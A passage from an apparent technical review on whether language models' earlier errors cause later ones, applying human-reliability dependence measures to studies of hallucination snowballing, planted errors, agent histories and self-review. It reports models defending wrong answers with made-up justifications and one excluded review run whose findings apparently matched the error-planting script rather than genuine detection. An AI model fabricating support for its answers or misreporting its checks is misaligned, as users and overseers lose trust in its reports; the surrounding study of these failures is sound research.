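The restriction also biases d in the other direction, because it selects responses by their outcomes. If a response contains m independent claims and a fixed number of them are unsupported, the expected d is −1/(m − 1), for the same reason as in short runs. If exactly one of eight claims is supported, the claim after it is always unsupported, and the claim after an unsupported one is unsupported six times in seven, so d is −0.14.

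This bias is strongest for the smallest model, because most of its responses contain no supported claims and the mixed ones tend to contain only one or two. If every response had eight independent claims and the same error rate, the restriction would lower d by about 0.11 for the 0.6B model, 0.03 for the 1.7B model and 0.01 for the two larger ones (calculated from the rates in the table). The restriction may therefore partly explain both the smallest model's low value of 0.06 and the apparent jump to 0.20 at the next size.

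Chakrabarti's data may already allow a cleaner control. Each model wrote 25 responses to every prompt, so one could compare pairs of claims within a prompt and remove differences between topics from the estimate. The repeated responses also make the published intervals doubtful, because Chakrabarti resampled individual responses rather than whole prompts.

### Changing the odds with a stronger model

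Chakrabarti also tried to show causation by changing how the models choose words. As the smaller model generates text, a larger model of the same family computes its own probability for every candidate word or part of a word. For each candidate, Chakrabarti subtracts the logarithm of the larger model's probability from the logarithm of the smaller model's. The average of these differences, weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, measures how much the two models' predictions differ overall. Chakrabarti calls the variance of these differences "risk".

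The intervention makes candidates less likely if their difference is far from the average, then adjusts the probabilities to keep the average the same. It acts for two tokens at a time, whenever the smaller model gives an unusually low probability to the larger model's first choice. Chakrabarti tried reducing the variance to a half or three quarters of its value, and also increasing it.

The rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by 35% to 74% in the best setting for each of six models from three families. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 0.35 to 0.13. Chakrabarti chose the best setting after seeing the results, which exaggerates the effect, and calls the figures a ceiling. Increasing the variance did not help in the four models where the comparison was possible, which is evidence against the idea that any disturbance to the text would have worked as well.

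A second version of the experiment intervened only between two consecutive unsupported claims, and Chakrabarti reports that this prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. The comparison with the control run is unfair because Chakrabarti picked responses in which the second claim was unsupported. The control run reuses the same random numbers and reproduces the original text, so the second claim is unsupported in every control run. An intervention that changes even one word can change the text that follows, and some of the new claims would be supported by chance alone.

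In mixed responses, the 8B model followed an unsupported claim with another one only half the time, so simply writing the second claim again might appear to prevent roughly half of the unsupported second claims.

| Model | Second claims prevented by the intervention | Expected from writing the claim again |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21–28% | 32% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50–52% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33–39% | 50% |

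The values in the last column, calculated from Chakrabarti's pair counts, may be too high because the chosen responses all contain at least two unsupported claims in a row and could be harder than average. Each result also rests on only 18 to 29 claims. A control group that changes only the random numbers would show how much of the effect is real.

Even a perfect result would not show whether the first error caused the later ones or they shared a cause. The intervention leaves the first unsupported claim in the text and changes only how later words are chosen, using guidance from a model with more knowledge. That guidance could improve the later claims whether or not the first claim had made them worse. To test whether it had, a researcher would have to correct the first claim, leave the rest of the context unchanged, and see whether the next claim is wrong less often.

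## Experiments that remove or plant an earlier error

To find out whether one error causes another, a researcher can change the earlier step, leave everything else unchanged, and see how often the next step goes wrong. Suppose a model has written 7 × 8 = 54 and must then calculate 6 × 9. The researcher makes two copies of the record, one with 54 and one with 56, and has the model continue each copy 1,000 times. If the model gets 6 × 9 wrong in 6% of the continuations after 54 and 1% of those after 56, the wrong line has raised the error rate by five percentage points, so d is 0.05.

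Finished runs cannot support that conclusion, because the runs in which a model wrote 54 on its own may differ from the rest in some other way, such as a confusing prompt, that also makes 6 × 9 go wrong. In the experiment, the researcher chooses which copy contains the error and keeps the model, the prompt and the position of the step the same in both. A common cause may therefore raise both error rates, but it cannot create a difference between them.

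Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that researchers should test by experiment any claim that an agent, a model that acts through tools, failed because of something in its history. Usually, a person or a model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a reader of transcripts cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose stopping the run partway, changing only the history that the model sees, and continuing from the same point.

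Experiments on language models have mostly used one of two designs. In a fresh-session design, the researcher takes a false claim from a model's answer and asks the model about it in a new conversation that doesn't contain the earlier error. In a planted-error design, the researcher writes errors into the record and measures the next step. Chakrabarti's intervention on consecutive claims used neither design, because it left the first false claim in place.

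### Asking about a false claim in a fresh session

The best-known fresh-session study is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, in which Muru Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading models of 2023. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and the correct answer was always yes. The other two asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of 12 one-way flights connected two cities. The correct answer in both of those sets was always no.

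The first word was "Yes" or "No" in 96% of GPT-4's responses and 98% of ChatGPT's, so both models nearly always answered before giving any reasoning. When the answer was wrong, they justified it in the explanation that followed.

GPT-4, for example, answered that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is actually 9685, so the multiplication is a new error, wrong regardless of what came before it. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it said no.

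They repeated this check for every wrong answer. The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which they added "Let's think step by step" to each question.

| Questions | Model | Wrong answers out of 500 | False claims rejected in a fresh session | Wrong answers with the step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | ChatGPT | 339 | 125 (37%) | 2 |
| Prime numbers | GPT-4 | 374 | 346 (93%) | 37 |
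| Senators | ChatGPT | 153 | 98 (64%) | 0 |
| Senators | GPT-4 | 435 | 323 (74%) | 0 |
| Flights | ChatGPT | 410 | 396 (97%) | 139 |
| Flights | GPT-4 | 442 | 417 (94%) | 21 |

The published rates average 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4 across the three sets. The ChatGPT figure is slightly doubtful, because the paper prints 98 out of 153 as 68.6% when it is 64.1%. If the count is right, ChatGPT's average is 66%.

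GPT-4 correctly rejected most of its false claims when asked about each one separately, so missing knowledge cannot fully explain these errors. The evidence is weaker for ChatGPT, which accepted nearly two thirds of its own false factors even in a fresh session.

However, the percentages are not estimates of d, because d also requires the rate of false claims after right answers, and Zhang and colleagues followed up only wrong ones. Their questions also make that comparison hard to make. A model that correctly calls a number prime has no factors to give, while a model that calls it composite can support its answer only with false factors. This design means that a wrong answer almost always leads to a false claim unless the model retracts the answer.

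Checking a claim is also a different task from producing one. GPT-4 had to produce two factors to defend its answer, but in the fresh session it only had to say whether a given number was a factor. All the claims it checked were false, so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. The study had no comparison set of true claims to show whether GPT-4 was doing this.

A small change would bring the design closer to measuring d. The researcher could ask whether 13 is a factor of 9677 once in a fresh session and once directly after the model's wrong answer. GPT-4 failed to reject its false factorisation in 28 of 374 fresh sessions, or 7.5%, but there is no matching figure for sessions with the wrong answer still in context.

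The step-by-step prompt shows why p and d need separate estimates. It cut GPT-4's wrong answers from 83% to 4%, but 55 of the 58 remaining wrong answers involved a false claim that GPT-4 rejected in a fresh session. Working before answering made the first error much rarer but did not make the model any better at recovering from an error once it had made one.

A search found no rerun of these questions on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is a single case described in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025). Gpt-oss-20b, an open model that reasons in writing before it answers, guessed that a scholar had received an honour "maybe in 2005", made up supporting details, became "fairly sure" of the date, and answered wrongly. This looks like snowballing, but there was no second run without the guess for comparison.

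*MM-Snowball* (2026) plants the false claim instead. A second model asks a question that presupposes something untrue about an image, and later questions build on it. *MM-Snowball* describes many of the resulting false answers as sound reasoning from the false premise. Those errors are inherited, so they provide little evidence about whether a model makes more new ones.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) bears on a related gap between checking a claim on request and noticing an error while working. The confidence ratings that four open models wrote mid-solution rarely reflected the models' mistakes.

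### Planting errors in a running total

Sinha and colleagues used the planted-error design in their running-total task. On each turn, the models had to look up one word in a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99, and add its number to the total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. The models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up a number or only had to add two numbers, so the difficulty lay in doing both while keeping a total.

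The fall in accuracy over a run had two possible explanations. A longer context might make any model less accurate, whatever the context contains, or the models might be reacting to their own earlier mistakes. In a natural run, context length and the number of mistakes grow together.

To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100.

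| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 and turn 100, all earlier answers right | Length of the record | Effect of a longer context |
| Turn 100 with right and with wrong earlier answers | Share of planted errors | Effect of earlier errors (self-conditioning) |

Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was right, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Length cannot explain the further fall, because all the records in the second comparison cover the same number of turns. Inherited errors, like those in the count that Serval raised by 10, cannot explain it either, because the researchers scored each update against the model's previous total.

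The paper shows the accuracies as curves and prints no values for them, but the conversion to d is simple under THERP's assumptions. Let e be the share of planted errors. If only turn 99 influences turn 100, and turn 99 is wrong with probability e, the error rate at turn 100 is

e[p + d(1 − p)] + (1 − e)p(1 − d) = p(1 − d) + ed.

This is a straight line with slope d. If the error rate rose from 5% with no planted errors to 25% with half the answers wrong (invented figures), d would be 0.20/0.5 = 0.4, which is nearest to THERP's high level.

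The same straight line would appear if all 99 earlier answers mattered equally and each wrong one added the same small amount to the error rate. A single error would then add only 0.4/99, or about 0.004. A reader who took the slope for d would assign high dependence to a model whose individual errors have almost no effect on later answers.

An experiment could measure dependence directly by planting one wrong answer at turn 99 and keeping every earlier turn correct. The rise in the error rate at turn 100 would then be the d in THERP's formulas. Moving the planted error back to turn 90 or turn 50 would show how long its influence lasts. The turns after the planted error should continue correctly from the wrong total, because returning to the true total would add a second wrong step to the record.

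Such a test needs more runs than Sinha and colleagues used. They sampled 100 runs for models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and 20 to 50 for the largest models, to save money. If a model is right about 90% of the time and runs are independent, the difference between two accuracies has a standard error of about 4 percentage points with 100 runs in each condition and 9 with 20. These samples are large enough to detect a steep fall in accuracy across the whole range of planted errors, but not a 5-point rise in the error rate at THERP's low dependence level.

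### Larger models, written reasoning and shorter histories

When the history contained no errors, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But even their accuracy fell when Sinha and colleagues raised the share of planted errors.

One of the paper's captions makes the stronger claim that self-conditioning increases with model size. Whether it does depends partly on the measure, as it did with Chakrabarti's ratio. Suppose errors in the history raise a small model's error rate from 40% to 60% and a large model's from 1% to 30%. The large model has more accuracy to lose, and its error rate rises by 29 percentage points, against 20 for the small model. But the small model loses a third of the accuracy it had after a clean history, and the large model loses only 29%.

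Sinha and colleagues got a different result with Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same regardless of the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. On that evidence, d is close to zero for these models on this task.

They suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving a task, may have weakened the habit of continuing a text in the same way. Or the cause may be that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. They read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers.

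That last observation raises a question about the scoring. A model that ignores its earlier answers and adds up all the numbers from the start will get the true total, not the planted total plus the new number. Under the paper's definition of a correct turn, this would be an error. Either the thinking models used the last total without mentioning it, or the scoring accepted the true total. If the scoring accepted it, a flat line would mean that the models recovered from the planted errors, not that they were unaffected by them. The problem hardly arises for models without written reasoning, since even the large ones could not reliably add more than six numbers in one turn.

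Gemma3 models, which have no special thinking mode, continued to self-condition when the prompt told them to think step by step. In this test, a planted wrong answer contradicts the correct reasoning above it, and the model may be reacting to the contradiction. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a program to generate flawed reasoning that matched the wrong answers, and accuracy still fell. When they removed earlier reasoning from the record, the models stopped reasoning altogether.

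The thinking result also applies only to errors in answers from earlier turns. Planted errors never appeared in the reasoning for the current turn, where gpt-oss-20b produced its guess about 2005 and then text supporting it. An error there stays in the context until the model finishes.

Other work on thinking models is mixed. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) counted how often models still reached the right answer in runs that contained a detected failure. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, thinking models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions, ordinary models recovered more often. These counts come from natural runs, so the failures may have been more serious for one kind of model than for the other.

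Sinha and colleagues also tried three remedies for models that self-condition.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma3 12B considerably, and the shorter the history, the better it did. An error's influence may therefore last beyond the next step, since deleting older turns would not change dependence if only the previous step mattered, as in THERP's chain. But a shorter history also reduces the harm from length alone, and the test does not separate the two effects. Dropping older turns works here because each step needs only the last total. It would not suit a task that relies on an instruction from turn 3, because that instruction would be lost.

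Asking the model to recheck its previous total before each answer had mixed results. Gemma3 models with written reasoning improved in the early turns, then collapsed sooner because the checks filled their context. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Sinha and colleagues found only a small gain from majority voting, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer is kept. They allowed the answers as much text in total as one written chain of reasoning would have used. The gain was probably small because every answer continues from the same history, so the same earlier error can affect them all.

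### Whether planted errors act as examples to copy

A planted error may affect a model differently from one the model made itself. Language models learn from examples in their context, and the prompt for the running total contained several worked examples. A history full of wrong answers could act as more examples, teaching the model that the answers are not supposed to be correct, in which case the experiment would measure imitation.

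There is good evidence that models copy planted answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers as the assistant's earlier turns and then asked the same question again. With five such turns, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming problems fell by 36% on average. They also gave seven small open models difficult science questions with four options. After two planted turns, 45% to 87% of a model's wrong answers matched the planted one, depending on the model. After ten, 75% to 99% did. A model that picked at random among the three wrong options would match the planted one a third of the time.

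Copying of this kind cannot explain the running-total result, because the next turn calls for a new number. If the last total was 212 and the next word is worth −31, repeating 212 would be an obvious mistake, and there is no sign that the models made it. If they were imitating earlier turns, they would have to be imitating something more general, such as giving plausible numbers without working them out.

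Sinha and colleagues accept this possibility and use it to explain self-conditioning. In their account, a model produces the most likely continuation of its context, which after many wrong answers is another wrong answer. A model's own mistakes would then work in the same way as planted ones, since both are wrong lines in the same format. That is a fair reply about the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, because a history in which half the answers are wrong is a much clearer pattern than one slip in 50 turns.

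The apparent source of an error also affects whether the model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from models' own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. The models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. An error planted in the assistant's turn may therefore imitate a natural one well, but the same error in a user's message does not.

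In Nam and colleagues' results, whether models were influenced more by their own earlier replies or by the user depended on the task. On controversial questions, models changed their stance more often when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply (28%) than as the user's (18%). On programming problems, a user's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 45%, while the model's own supposed mistakes lowered it by 36%.

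Natural errors also differ from planted ones in that they tend to occur where the model is weak. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The training raised accuracy after planted mistakes in new tests by 43% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. But it did not reliably help when the models made several attempts at a problem and could see their own failures. The researchers point out that in this situation a model may also be unable to solve the problem at all. Planting an error removes that common cause, so the experiment gives evidence about whether one error causes another. For the same reason, the error rate will usually be lower after a planted error than after a natural one.

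A researcher can get closer to natural conditions by starting from errors the model made itself. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) takes models' own wrong solutions to 131 mathematics problems, cuts them off at points from 10% to 90% of their length, and generates 32 continuations from each to see how well models recover as they get deeper into a wrong solution. To estimate d, a researcher would also need a copy of each shortened solution with the first wrong step and everything that depends on it corrected. The difference in new errors between the two versions over the next few steps would then be the effect of a natural error on a problem where the model is prone to make it.

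### Agents whose errors change files and databases

An error in the running total exists only as text. An agent's error can also change a file, a database or a booking, and correcting the text does not undo that change.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in agents by reading existing notes on failed runs from three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) resembled it. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise this kind of transcript reading, and because the notes cover only failed runs, they don't show how often successful runs contain the same behaviour. An agent may also repeat a useless search because it can't produce a better one. Sinha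 and colleagues say that judging steps in these tasks is subjective, and they base their main argument on the running total.

ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software, changes the files instead of the record. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each repair started from a correct copy of the code, and 36.5% when they worked on the code their earlier attempts had left. The rise of 22 percentage points in the failure rate is a causal effect, but it doesn't measure d, because broken code from one repair can make a later repair fail even if the agent does its new work correctly. The figure also averages over earlier repairs that succeeded and ones that failed.

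In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed the record of a run but left the error in place. Their agents had to fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each slot and saving it. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value, stopped each one two thirds of the way through, and had another model, GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5, take over. The wrong value remained saved in every run, but the new model saw one of four versions of the record.

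| Record shown to the new model | Next slots filled correctly |
|---|---|
| Original record | 50% |
| Record altered to show that the agent had saved the right value | 44% |
| Original record plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original record plus a note that names the error and gives the right value | 66% |

The altered record resembles the error-free history in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, but here it made the results worse. One plausible reason is that nothing in it prompts the model to return to the slot. If the model were simply copying from the record, the results should have improved, because the record contained the right value.

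The percentages cover up to three slots per run that still needed a right value, and in 272 of the 319 runs the wrongly filled slot was one of them. The percentages therefore combine repair of the old error with success at new steps, while d concerns only success at new steps. Many continuations also ran out of steps, which may have exaggerated the difference between the records. Since the errors came from other models, the experiment does not test how a model reacts to its own errors.

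In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues changed both the record and the database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. When a database change had not gone through, the model completed 28% of tasks after a false report of success and 45% after a true report of failure. When the change had gone through, it completed 49% after the same report of success, which was now true, and 38% after a false report of failure.

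For agents, then, researchers can measure either the effect of seeing an earlier error or its total effect. They measure the effect of seeing it by changing the record and leaving files and databases alone. Measuring the total effect requires going back to the point before the error and continuing one copy of the run with the error and one without it. Deleting the error only from the record leaves a clean history alongside damaged files and databases, a combination that Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn an agent might never meet in practice.

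All of these tests depend on restoring a run exactly, which is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a tool-using task, restored each one several times, and continued with a fixed program in place of the model. In one version, the task's tools failed at random 5% of the time. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but in 9 of the 24 states they departed from the original run. At a tool failure rate of 20%, they departed from it in 20 states. The saved files were identical in every byte but didn't include the current position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position as well, all the copies matched the original run.

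A study of planted errors can check whether restoring a run affects the error rate by including restored runs with no changes. If their error rate differs from that of uninterrupted runs, the restoration has affected the result, and the researcher cannot attribute the whole difference between planted-error runs and uninterrupted runs to the planted error.

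## Calculating the reliability of a procedure and its checks

An analyst can use p and d to calculate how often a procedure runs without error and how often its checks miss an error. Dependence makes the checks miss more errors. Its effect on the chance of an error-free run depends on how the analyst measured p.

### The chance of a faultless run

Take a procedure of 20 steps in which 2% of all steps go wrong, so p is 0.02. The first step succeeds with probability 1 − p. In a faultless run every later step follows a success, so each has an error rate of p(1 − d). The chance that all n steps succeed is therefore

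(1 − p)[1 − p(1 − d)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The second and third columns of the table use this assumption. In the last two, the error rate stays at 0.02 after a success and rises to p + d(1 − p) only after an error. All figures are calculated rather than measured.

| Level | Faultless runs, if 2% of all steps fail | Errors per run | Faultless runs, if 2% of steps fail after a success | Errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
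| Zero | 0.668 | 0.40 | 0.668 | 0.40 |
| Low | 0.681 | 0.40 | 0.668 | 0.42 |
| Moderate | 0.706 | 0.40 | 0.668 | 0.46 |
| High | 0.810 | 0.40 | 0.668 | 0.75 |
| Complete | 0.980 | 0.40 | 0.668 | 3.71 |

Under the first assumption, runs that contain any error average 1.2 errors at zero dependence and 2.1 at high dependence. Under the second assumption, dependence only adds errors after the first, so the chance of an error-free run stays at 0.668.

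The first assumption suits an error rate counted over all the steps of complete trajectories, and the second suits a rate measured only on steps with a correct history, as when recording stops at the first mistake. An analyst who measures a 2% error rate on correct histories and mistakenly enters it as p under high dependence will expect 81% of runs to be faultless, when the true figure is 67%.

It is safer to measure the error rate after a success directly, because the calculation then doesn't need d. Guo and colleagues use that rate in their formula for error-free runs, but for this purpose they fitted it to the curve of final accuracy against puzzle length instead of measuring it. They acknowledge that the fitted and true rates agree only under an error model they did not verify. Their separate step rates imply low dependence, so using the overall error rate instead makes little difference.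 An error rate of 3.1% after a correct step gives about a 53% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, compared with 51% for independent errors at the overall rate of 3.3%.

Both calculations also assume that all runs are equally hard. In the earlier mixture, half the runs had an error rate of 0.02 and half had 0.18, and the pooled d was 0.071 although no error affected another. Over 20 steps, 67% of the easy runs and 2% of the hard ones would have no errors, or 34% of all runs. Putting the pooled p and d into the formula gives only 14%, because the formula assumes that the effect of one step on later ones fades quickly, whereas an easy run stays easy to the end. If runs differ this much, the analyst should calculate the success rate for each group and average the results.

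### When clusters do harm

Many jobs can absorb a few errors, and for those the spread in the number of errors matters as well as the average. If errors follow the chain with a constant p and d, steps j places apart have a covariance of dʲ × p(1 − p). Adding all these covariances to the variances of the single steps gives, for a long run, a variance of about

np(1 − p) × (1 + d)/(1 − d).

The last factor is 1 for independent errors, 1.11 at low dependence, 1.33 at moderate and 3 at high. In a run of only 20 steps, the factor for high dependence is 2.8. The factor has no such limit under complete dependence, because the steps in a run are then either all right or all wrong.

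Suppose a model fills in 1,000 records, with a 0.02 probability of error on each, and the people who use the records can tolerate 30 errors. The average is 20 errors per run whether or not the errors are dependent. The total would exceed 30 in about 1% of runs if errors were independent, and in about 10% under high dependence (both figures are calculated). Low dependence would barely change the 1% figure.

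Other procedures tolerate isolated errors but fail if two consecutive steps are wrong. In the 20-step procedure with p = 0.02, the chance of two errors in a row is 0.7% at zero dependence, 2.4% at low, 5.1% at moderate and 9.7% at high. It drops to 2% at complete dependence, because 98% of runs then contain no errors. The drop occurs because the calculation holds the overall error rate at 0.02. If the error rate after a correct step is held at 0.02 instead, the chance rises with each level of dependence and reaches 32% at complete dependence.

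### A step and its check

Dependence between two steps reduces reliability most when the second step is meant to catch errors in the first. Human reliability analysts call such a check a recovery factor, and in Bell and Swain's procedure they add it after calculating the tasks' success and failure probabilities.

Suppose a step fails with probability 0.02 and its check misses an error with a basic probability of 0.1. The chance of an undetected error is 0.02 × [0.1 + d(1 − 0.1)]. The last column covers 20 steps, each with its own check, on the assumption that the steps are independent and the model repairs every error the check finds.

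| Level | Check misses an error | Undetected error at one step | No undetected error in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.10 | 0.0020 | 0.96 |
| Low | 0.145 | 0.0029 | 0.94 |
| Moderate | 0.23 | 0.0046 | 0.91 |
| High | 0.55 | 0.011 | 0.80 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.020 | 0.67 |

With a basic miss probability of 0.1, an independent check catches 90% of errors, while a highly dependent one catches only 45%. When dependence is high, improving the checker's skill helps little. Cutting its basic miss probability from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the chance of an undetected error only from 0.011 to 0.0101, because the miss rate cannot fall below d, which is 0.5 for high dependence. Leaving the basic miss probability at 0.1 and reducing dependence from high to low lowers the chance of an undetected error to 0.0029.

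The table leaves out false alarms. Under high dependence the check prevents 0.009 errors per step, so it adds more errors than it removes if it also leads the model to introduce errors into more than about 0.9% of the correct steps.

When checks are dependent, adding more of them helps less than the basic probabilities would imply. Four checks, each highly dependent on the one before, would leave undetected errors in 0.0018 of steps, only slightly better than a single independent check. If all four were independent, the proportion would fall to 0.000002.

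Nuclear analysts distrust numbers that small. *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* (Presley, Parry and colleagues, 2016) describes guidance that the combined probability of all the human failures in one accident sequence should not go below about 0.00001 without a justification. The guidance sets this minimum because nobody can rule out a common cause that the analysis left out, such as a heart attack. Analysts have often treated the figure as an absolute limit, sometimes relaxing it to 0.000001.

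Presley and colleagues see two drawbacks in a blanket floor. A sequence with two or three chances of recovery can get the same probability as one with four or five, and the floor doesn't show how to improve the plant. They also list shared causes that defeat several layers of defence, including a wrong mental model of the plant that persists through a whole accident. An ambiguous instruction could likewise defeat several language model checks. But the value of 0.00001 is based on judgement about human crews, and there is no reason to apply it to software.

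Measuring d for a check takes a slightly different method, because a check has nothing to miss when the step is right. The researcher needs the rate m at which the check misses errors in the work it is meant to guard and a basic miss probability p from reviews without the suspected link. Then

d = (m − p)/(1 − p).

This is Yang and Park's estimator with a measured p instead of an assumed one. It attributes only the misses above the rate p to dependence. If the errors used to measure p are easier to spot than the ones the model makes, p will be too low and d too high.

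### A model checking its own work in the same context

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) provides the figures that best fit this formula. Tsui placed the same wrong answer either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The questions ranged from trivial ones, such as 1 + 1 with the wrong answer 3, through school mathematics, to harder problems containing mistakes that language models had made.

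Tsui's "self-correction blind spot" compares how often a model reaches the right answer after an error in its own reply with how often it does so after the same error in the user's message. It is 1 minus the ratio of the first accuracy to the second. If p is the failure rate when the error is in the user's message and m is the failure rate when it is in the model's own reply, the blind spot is 1 − (1 − m)/(1 − p), which equals d.

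Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, it averaged 0.645, which is closest to THERP's high dependence level. The next table gives some individual results, with d recalculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy after a user's error | Accuracy after its own error | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Trivial | 0.822 | 0.692 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | School mathematics | 0.884 | 0.328 | 0.63 |
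| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Harder mathematics | 0.382 | 0.080 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Trivial | 0.997 | 0.427 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | School mathematics | 0.974 | 0.655 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Harder mathematics | 0.877 | 0.576 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Trivial | 0.958 | 0.850 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | School mathematics | 0.889 | 0.916 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Harder mathematics | 0.625 | 0.656 | −0.05 |

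No single dependence level describes any of these models across all the question sets. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, ranges from moderate to complete. The DeepSeek model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on written reasoning that includes corrections, has a d near zero on two sets and moderate on the third. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B has d values of 0.46, 0.69 and 0.32.

Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction data Tsui examined contains no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two collections of reasoning data contains 30 and 170. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning with corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Without any training, adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Every answer in these tests was wrong, so the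 tests don't measure how often adding "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

In the test, unlike in a real check, nobody asked the model to review its reply. It could stop after its own wrong answer, whereas an error in the user's message called for a response. The values of d therefore apply to a model left to notice its own mistake, and an explicit request to check might lower them.

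Tsui had planted these errors, and the results were very different for errors the models made themselves. When Tsui showed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters their own uncorrected errors as part of a user's message, they reached the right answer only 4% to 11% of the time, so the miss rate was still about 90% or more without the link to the original reply. We can't calculate d from these errors, because Tsui selected only ones the models had left uncorrected, which fixes m at 1. But the results suggest that small models miss most of their own mistakes for a reason that a new conversation doesn't remove, probably that they can't solve the problem.

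### The same model in a fresh session

Song (2026) found in *Cross-Context Review* that having the same model review the finished work in a new session makes surprisingly little difference. Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and asked the same model to review them.

| Review | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Same session, first review | 28.3% |
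| Same session, second review | 22.7% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 21.8% |
| Fresh session, with the finished work only | 27.1% |

With the fresh session with the finished work as the basic case, p is 0.729 and m for the first same-session review is 0.717, so d is about −0.04, which means no dependence. This result depends on the exclusion of one of the three same-session runs. Song excluded it because most of its recorded findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Including that run lowers the same-session figure to 24.2% and raises d to about 0.11, which is nearest to THERP's moderate level.

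The design may also understate dependence. Song planted the errors in finished work, so the earlier conversation presumably contained no reasoning that led to them or defended them, as it usually would if the model had made the mistakes itself.

Song finds that a second review in the same session scores lower than a fresh one (21.7% against 28.6%) on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. The second review was made with the first in context, and the language of the review also differed, so the session was not the only difference between the two conditions.

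Even the fresh session missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors. It also reported an average of 3.1 findings per piece that matched no planted error, though some may have been real problems that Song had not planted. With checks this weak, it matters little whether d is 0 or 0.1.

### A different model as the checker

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the same 30 pieces and added GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as outside reviewers. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

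The first figure gives a rough estimate of the dependence between two fresh reviews by the same model. If each finds 27.1% of the errors, independent reviews would together find 46.9%. The shortfall implies a d of about 0.21, or moderate dependence. But Song also reports that, of the errors found by at least one of two same-model reviews, both found 52%. If that describes the same pair of reviews, each found about 32% and d is about 0.5, or high dependence, so the published numbers are consistent with both levels.

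This dependence must come from a common cause, since neither session had access to the other. Some errors are harder for Claude to spot than others, and starting a fresh session doesn't change that.

The mixed pair has no usable d, because the calculation needs the share of errors that each reviewer found alone. The pair's higher total also does not prove that the two models' misses are less dependent. The gain may have come from adding a better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a different model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The results come from a single-author preprint, a program matched the findings to the errors by location and keywords, and the records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output.

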